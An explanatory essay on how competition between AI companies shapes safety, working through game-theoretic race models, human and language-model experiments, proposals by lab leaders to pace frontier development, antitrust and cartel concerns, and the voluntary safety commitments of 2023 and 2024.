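Rivalry makes AI companies reluctant to show one another their work. It also lowers the care each company takes with its own work, even if its managers are sensible and know that a disaster would ruin them.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 80 percent of the time. Each fast firm also adds an independent 10 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms.

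If both firms are careful, each can expect 50. If only one is fast, it can expect 72 (90 percent of 80), and the careful firm can expect 18 (90 percent of 20). If both are fast, they have an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and each can expect 40.5.

| A firm's expected value | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 18 |
| Fast | 72 | 40.5 |

Speed gives each firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get 40.5 each instead of the 50 they could have had. Both firms are taking their own ruin into account, since the payoffs in the table already include it.

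In this example, when one firm speeds up against a careful rival, the rival's expected value falls by 32. Its lower chance of winning the prize accounts for 30 of that, and the added risk of disaster for only 2.

The table leaves out outsiders' losses. If a disaster would cause outsiders a loss of 1,000, their expected loss is zero when both firms are careful and 190 when both are fast. Charging each fast firm 23 in advance would make both choose care, though a fast firm adds up to 100 to outsiders' expected losses. So a charge far below the expected harm can stop a race, provided somebody collects it before the disaster.

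The result also depends on how much speed improves a firm's chance of winning. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 54 percent of the time, each firm would do better to be careful whatever its rival did. If the risk of disaster were much higher, each firm would choose care if it could trust the other to do the same, which affects whether rivals can slow down together.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

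Most later models of AI races build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

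A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, where e measures the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. But the team might have won without the cut, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

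s = µ / (en)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, and it is 80 percent. A larger µ makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

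Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. For µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

If everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how close the second team is. The second team can win only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap between their capabilities. With e = 1, trying to overtake stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety level has dropped to the size of the gap. A leader who is ahead by 0.1 therefore accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster to keep its rival from overtaking.

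Adding teams usually makes this race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weaker teams skimp on safety, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

### What rivals know about each other

The finding that ignorance is safest, which would weigh against making AI companies more open, depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) showed this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They studied two states racing for a military technology and let a lead improve a state's odds without guaranteeing a win. The "decisiveness" of the race is how much a lead improves those odds. A lead of 0.1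 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 5, and a 99 percent chance if it is 50.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so openness usually lowers the risk compared with each state knowing only its own capability. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the eventual loser can cause a disaster too. Armstrong's model leaves out that possibility, though at least one of the companies behind the break-ins of 2026 must have been trailing.

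A long lead can make the leader careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide computing power between performance and safety. A large enough subsidy to one of them makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the others can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase that chance. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize doesn't grow as the leader's system improves, so a leader with no close rival has no reason to keep hurrying.

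*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), from a team at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it built up a private risk, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

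Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. Their position in the race explained their choices better than their attitudes to risk did. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and people playing for small sums may not behave like a company's board. But the risk in the experiment fell on the person who took it, so the results are evidence that competition can reduce care even without an externality.

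### When nobody wants the prize

Some heads of AI companies say the technology might kill everyone, yet they spend billions of dollars a year building it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how that could be rational. Firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. With more firms, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

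Suppose five firms are racing, and whichever wins has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 100 if the system is safe. The expected value of winning is therefore 40 minus 60, or −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built the system. But a firm that drops out still faces the 60 percent risk from the other four, so it expects −60. A firm that stays in faces the same risk but also has a one-in-five chance of winning, which adds a fifth of 40, or 8. It expects −52, so it stays in the race.

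A worse catastrophe wouldn't change the firm's decision. If the loss were 1,000, staying in would be worth −592 and dropping out −600, so staying in would still be better by 8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the loss cancels out in the same way in a model of when to deploy. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so its size doesn't affect the timing.

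In the example, this holds only because the firm believes leaving would not reduce the risk at all. If leaving cut the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 59 percent, it would save the firm an expected 10 on a loss of 1,000, more than the 8 it gives up. So the claim "they'll do it anyway" needs to be almost exactly true, and a company that relies on it should be able to explain why its own work doesn't speed up its rivals or add to the danger.

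The model also suggests that a firm may ask for regulation because rules for everyone would let it spend more on safety without falling behind, as the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the model's authors work, points out. This motive is selfish, but it differs from the regulatory capture that Sacks alleges. Limiting the firms' computing power doesn't reliably help. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can lower the risk, because the firms spend part of them on safety.

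### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can either launch an AI product now or test it privately and launch later. An early launch wins a larger share of the market. It also shows everyone whether the product is safe, more reliably than private tests do. Because the two products are built in similar ways, each firm learns something about its own product from the other's launch.

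Choi and his co-authors assume that an early launch would lose money on average if it brought no later benefits. If testing were perfect, the two firms would jointly do better by waiting, but each may launch early for fear of losing the market. If testing is poor and the products are very similar, each may wait for the other to find out whether the product is safe, even when the firms would jointly do better by launching. As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, the model's outcome changes from a race to the bottom to too little early launching, and then to no early launches.

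In some cases a race to the bottom happens only because each firm expects the other to launch. Choi and colleagues compare this to the fear of missing out.

AI companies do learn from each other's failures, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement in July. But the model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. A company can't recall a pathogen, so learning from a rival's launch helps only when the accident is small.

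The paper also adds to the case for liability. It shows that a firm with no rivals launches at the right time for society if it pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the combined gains to itself and its customers. If customers gain 50 for every 100 of profit, the firm should pay for two-thirds of the harm. Even with liability set this way, competing firms can still race and launch too early.

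### How much a race speeds up AI

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size of this effect. He models three competing AI labs and compares them with the same labs under a common rule on how fast to go. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

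Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, and the lab chooses a constant share of it for research on stronger models. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. The monthly hazard rate for a catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)v] exp(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which lasts as long as the model does. k(F)v is the danger of training stronger models that nobody understands yet, and it grows with v, the speed at which capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. It grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research reduces all later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. The cumulative hazard H is the total of λ over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

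Slowing down means spending more months exposed to danger at each level of capability, but also reaching each level with more safety knowledge. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. At racing speed, this value is 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, one more month of delay lowers it by about two percentage points.

Suppose three evenly matched labs are racing, and one considers delaying by a month. Its profits would arrive later, which costs it 0.25 percent of its expected value. It would also be less likely to win commercial leadership, which Gan assumes is half of what the industry has at stake. That costs another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. But its delay reduces only the danger from its own models, a third of the industry's total. So it accepts the delay only if the safety benefit of all three labs delaying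 by a month would be worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

A common rule slows all three labs together. Nobody falls behind, and all of the danger decreases, so a month's delay has to be worth only 0.25 percent. Labs under such a rule would go far more slowly:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
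| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are his own.

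In the table, the share of the improvement that comes from ending the race depends on whether we remove the race or the externality first. Removing the race first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that the common rule brings. If we first make each lab count all of the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the race then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The problems multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger it creates gives three times the weight to every reason for hurrying. Fixing either one would therefore help a great deal in this model.

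The common rule maximizes the three labs' joint value, as a single company owning all of them would. It is not the best outcome for the public, because that value leaves out both the deaths of outsiders and what customers lose by waiting nearly six years.

### What Gan's numbers depend on

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they describe a scenario and are not estimates. He assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore calculates how much an early arrival must be worth if labs race this hard, and doesn't predict that they will.

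Changing the inputs one at a time gives these chances of catastrophe:

| Change | Labs racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% | 25% | 3.8% |
| A head start counts half as much | 49% | 5.8% |
| A head start counts twice as much | 81% | 5.8% |
| The prize is a quarter of the industry's value | 49% | 5.8% |
| Two labs | 53% | 5.8% |
| Every lab puts 25% into safety | 54% | 4.1% |

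The race is much more dangerous than the common rule in every row, but how much more varies a lot. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down at all. People who think safety research needs the most capable models to make progress should therefore expect less from an early slowdown than Gan does.

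The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the improvement on average. Below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize for arriving first, because they want their profits sooner and count only a third of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though those don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

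The value of a head start is hard to judge. OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot, yet Anthropic reported more revenue in 2026, so being first has not decided this market so far. But Choi et al. describe a feedback loop in which a lab with better models uses them to build the next ones faster. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a few months' lead could become decisive.

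In the row with more safety spending, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which cancels part of the benefit. A scheme that audits safety but does not limit speed, such as the White House accord, would face the same problem.

Publishing research could slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to the danger from a single shared frontier. But in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. Gan treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the model also omits people who would use published methods to do harm.

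### One lab slowing down alone

If a single lab cut its research to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction from applying the rule to every lab. That would greatly benefit the world, but by Gan's formulas the lab would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to roughly one in a hundred.

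Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer pace, because its competitors should then slow down too. Gan finds that when the labs are nearly level, a small slowdown by one can make the others go slower or faster, depending on how large the prize is compared with the value each lab keeps whoever wins. Labs in his model choose one pace for the whole period and can't react to each other along the way, unlike firms in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026).

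A promise by all three labs to keep to the common pace would not hold in Gan's model either. At that pace, another month of delay is worth 0.25 percent, but a lab acting alone would accept the delay only if it were worth about 8.3 percent, so each lab would gain by quietly speeding up.

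## When rival firms can slow down together

Whether rivals can keep a promise to slow down together depends partly on how dangerous speed is. In the two-firm example, a fast firm beat a careful one 80 percent of the time. Speed added only a 10 percent chance of a disaster that ruined both firms, so each went fast whatever its rival did. The table shows the same example with higher risks.

| A firm's expected value | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
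|---|---|---|
| Each fast firm adds 50%: careful | 50 | 10 |
| Each fast firm adds 50%: fast | 40 | 12.5 |
| Each fast firm adds 70%: careful | 50 | 6 |
| Each fast firm adds 70%: fast | 24 | 4.5 |

At 50 percent, a firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is being careful or being fast. Both firms being careful and both being fast are therefore stable outcomes, but the firms are four times better off when both are careful. At 70 percent, a firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

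The thresholds follow from the payoffs. Let d be the risk that each fast firm adds. If its rival is careful, a firm expects 80(1 − d) from going fast and 50 from being careful, so care is the better choice once d passes 37.5 percent. If its rival is fast, the firm expects 50(1 − d)² from going fast and 20(1 − d) from being careful, so care is the better choice once d passes 60 percent.

Between 37.5 and 60 percent, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At 50 percent, it should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 5 chance that the rival will be careful too. At 40 percent, that threshold rises to 3 in 4.

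Each firm acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the true figure is 50 percent, but one firm thinks it is 30 percent and goes fast. Its rival knows the true figure and expects the first firm to go fast, so it goes fast too, because its expected payoff is 12.5 if it goes fast and 10 if it goes slow. At the true risk, they then have a 1 in 4 chance of avoiding disaster. One optimistic firm is enough to start this race unless the other puts the risk above 60 percent. Evidence of danger that every firm can see may therefore do more good than the same evidence held by one firm, because each firm also learns what its rivals now believe.

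Few people think that a single lab adds a 37.5 percent chance of disaster, but the thresholds depend on how much speed matters and how much a disaster costs each firm. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 60 percent of the time, they would fall to about 17 and 20 percent. They would fall to the same figures if speed mattered as much as before but a disaster cost each firm 100 in addition to the lost market. Making firms bear more of the harm can therefore let them jointly stop a race that they otherwise could not.

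### A model of pacing

Real companies can also watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that do this. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety, which covers alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

The danger depends on D, how far the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety. When D is zero or negative, there is no risk. When D is positive, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur, at a hazard rate that does not fall as D increases. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing AI stays dangerous until safety catches up.

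A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits proportional to

exp(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much its own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them, with α larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard λ. This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from D = 0 worth exactly as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. They find three regions:

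- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot keep up a shared slower pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. Each firm gains from its own progress (α) and loses from its rival's (β), so when both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is higher than that, both would prefer to pace together. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full (1 − g)α. Between these two values is the middle region, where both firms would rather slow down together but may race anyway. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it grows as firms take more from each other by advancing.

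As an invented example, suppose racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 100 percent a year, its rival's racing lowers them at a rate of 60 percent a year, and safety advances at half the speed of racing. Pacing becomes possible at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, or about an 18 percent chance of disaster over a year. Racing stops being an equilibrium at a hazard rate of 0.5, or about a 39 percent chance.

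In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that never slows down. If the firm slows down, it ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, and even that small loss is enough to make it race.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader stops when its systems are some distance ahead of safety and waits. Once the firms are level, they advance together only as fast as safety improves. This works only if safety isn't too far behind. When the gap is large, waiting means a long period of danger and lost growth, so the firms prefer to keep racing. A slowdown that the companies could sustain this year might therefore be impossible once their systems are further ahead of safety.

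### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh's firms normally see each other's progress at once. Real labs often use a model internally for months before they release it.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races gets ahead by L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can only match the cheat's speed, so the lead lasts. With the invented numbers above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 50 percent a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing still holds:

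| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.25 | about 7 months |
| 0.3 | about 14 months |
| 0.4 | about 35 months |
| 0.5 or more | pacing holds at any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is only just high enough to justify slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

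The model makes pacing easier by assuming that both firms know exactly how far safety has advanced and how dangerous it is to go beyond that point, when in practice they disagree about both. But it also assumes that a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier.

### What people do in experimental races

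If the theory is right, people should become more careful as speed becomes riskier for them personally, and they should copy their rivals when that risk is moderate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested both ideas on 338 people recruited online. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. The winner then risked losing everything. The probability of that loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

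The payoffs imply very different games. Over nine rounds, the average length, these are the expected earnings of players who always make the same move:

| A player's expected earnings | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

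At 10 percent, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so their choice is not a failure to cooperate. At 60 percent, as in the two-firm example at 50 percent, each player does best by matching the other.

The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. The rival's last move predicted players' choices better. When the players were level and a player had just made a safe move, that player's odds of making an unsafe move next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe move. After both had played safe, a player who was one step ahead had about 26 percent lower odds of making an unsafe move, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis.

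The experiment supports the importance of expectations better than it supports the idea that danger alone makes people slow down. But its findings about copying are exploratory, and because every participant had a rival, it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people with seven language models that each played the same game 60 times. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models, with two Claude models at 22 and 33 percent. Each model kept to a fairly narrow style, while people used nearly every style the researchers identified.

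These rates are weak evidence of how safe the models are in other settings. In a separate check, an eighth, smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Renaming the moves also changed its choices. A simulated race between language models is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about companies, or even people.

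*Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), a much larger project, tested whether competition generally makes people behave worse. Christoph Huber and his co-authors invited research teams to design experiments, chose 45 of the 95 designs at random, and assigned 18,123 online participants among them. On average, competition had a small negative effect on moral behaviour. The effect varied a great deal between designs, more than chance would explain, so a single experiment could easily give a misleading answer.

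Experiments with small stakes can show which way people react and what they respond to, but not how large the reaction would be in a company. A participant can lose only a few dollars, and no outsider is hurt. An AI company has a board, lawyers, staff who may object and investors who may complain if it waits. Some of these would make it more careful than an anonymous player, and others less careful. Huber's small average effect is a reason to doubt that competition corrupts everyone, but one optimistic or unscrupulous firm may be enough to cause a race.

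### Amodei, Altman and Pachocki

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman publicly agreed and backed independent safety evaluations (Republic World, *I Love Technology but I Love People More*). Altman had said in July that the industry might have to pace development while society adapted (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That month, more than 1,200 AI company employees also asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

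Such statements are weak evidence of what a company will do, because a firm is better off with a careful rival whatever it intends. In the 50 percent example, a firm that plans to go fast expects 40 if its rival is careful and 12.5 if it isn't, so even that firm has a reason to call for restraint. Its rivals need evidence they can check.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as an AI safety metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on a logarithmic scale as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. After OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece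 of text a typical probability of about 37 percent, and the newer model about 47 percent.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will go beyond until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring what their models do. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule, with perplexity as the measure of capability and the milestone as the measure of safety. Publishing scores for internal models would also shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects AI to produce a burst of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, so he thinks the companies have little time to agree.

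Perplexity has serious limitations as a measure, some of which Pachocki lists himself. Developers test on different data, and teaching a model to reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still race. Diario TI points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says different labs' scores are not directly comparable.

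Altman and Greg Brockman backed common limits on 30 November. They cited the cost of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for standards that would let a company be cautious without falling behind, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But they didn't say what the first limit should be, who would verify it or what the penalty would be for crossing it. The missing penalty may matter least, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the prospect that everyone will start racing again is enough to deter a breach at moderate levels of danger, provided that rivals can see it.

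Amodei's second essay, published the same day, relies on legislation. He wants companies to be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The difference fits the theory, since a firm will accept a longer delay when its rivals must accept it too. But a firm that wanted credit for caution without slowing itself much would propose the same thing.

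### Antitrust law

Any agreement among the companies themselves could be illegal. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement to limit output without considering whether it had benefits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines this problem for the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic raised as a possibility in June.

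Safety would probably not excuse an agreement between AI companies to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would have to make a very similar argument about racing.

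Fear of an antitrust investigation can also deter cooperation that turns out to be legal. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. It dropped the case within months, but the investigation may have discouraged other companies from making similar agreements. Lawfare describes a similar fear among AI labs, and Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination they would permit.

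Companies take less legal risk when they share test methods, set technical standards through an open process, or lobby together for a law. Each can also decide on its own to slow down while it watches the others, which is all that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, but a court might treat public appeals for rivals to follow as evidence of an agreement. A statute that required everyone to wait would remove most of the legal risk. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that want a common slowdown a reason to ask the government for one, and critics then describe the request as an attempt to capture the regulator.

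### The cartel objection

Competitors who agree to move slowly are not always acting in the public interest. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay devices to reduce car pollution. They settled without admitting guilt. Firms can agree to delay safety measures as easily as dangerous products, and outsiders may struggle to tell which they are delaying.

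An agreed slowdown could be profitable even if the danger were imaginary. Suppose five companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with one another. If they all halved their spending, they would together save $50 billion a year and could keep selling their existing models. Customers would wait longer for better ones. The companies' enthusiasm for a common limit is therefore poor evidence that the limit is needed.

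Others repeat David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, as saying that Amodei's rules would let incumbents "write the rules and close the club behind them". Le Pogam also says that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model.

Someone writing on Anthropic's behalf, in a post archived by The Code, replies that the company tries to support rules that burden the leaders and spare challengers. California's safety law exempts companies below $500 million, and Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only the best models while others caught up. Such a rule would shrink the leaders' advantage but still help them, because a challenger that caught up would then face testing and delays that the incumbents already knew how to manage.

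The terms of an agreement are a better guide to whether it is a cartel than its supporters' motives. If companies limit training until outside judges find that someone has met a published safety milestone, they can still compete on price and on everything below the limit. An agreement that covered prices or customers, or let the members decide when it ended, would look much more like a cartel. Pachocki's proposal has a milestone, but nobody has said who would judge whether it has been met.

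The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists another complaint, that the industry is asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. This is only partly right in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where any firm can slow down alone but can't make its rivals follow, and may lose if they don't.

### Developers outside the agreement

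Chinese companies and the developers of open-weight models might ignore an American slowdown. Amodei says that US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

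A slowdown can still work for a while when a rival outside it is behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower is expected to race until it catches up, because the leader's AI creates the danger. A rival six to 12 months behind would catch up in that time if American labs paused completely, and in one to two years if they went at half speed. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are just over four months behind, so they would catch up in only about eight or nine months at half speed.

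Those figures assume that the followers' pace doesn't depend on the leaders'. Followers that copy American methods or train on the output of American models would slow down too, so the lead would last longer. Export controls on chips might also extend the lead. But a determined rival could speed up once it saw a chance to win.

The lead therefore limits how long a purely American slowdown can last before its supporters must either end it or persuade the outsiders to join. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. If so, agreement would depend on whether both governments believed the danger was high and could see what the other's labs were doing. Open-weight developers are harder to include, since there are more of them and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

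## What happened to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

Before their leaders discussed slowing down together, the American AI companies had each made their own safety commitments. Most of these are in public documents, so we can compare what a company promised with what it did when keeping the promise became expensive.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The companies promised to have their models red-teamed, meaning that insiders and outsiders would probe them for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, share information about risks with governments and one another, and report publicly on what each new model could and couldn't do.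 The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies intended to keep them until laws on the same subjects took effect, but they named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking the promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies that had signed the commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but never described how would also have scored zero, so those scores measure disclosure more than security.

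Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models by how dangerous they were, using a system based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models, and to wait until they were adequate. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

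OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The company would rate models from low to critical in four areas of danger, and it promised not to release a model that still rated above medium with its safeguards in place, or keep developing one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024, under which it would put a model on hold or take further precautions if the model came close to a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready.

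That same month 16 companies, including all five American frontier developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety policy by February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risk below those thresholds. This last promise matters most to the argument about private stewardship, because a company would have to keep it when it had the most to lose by stopping.

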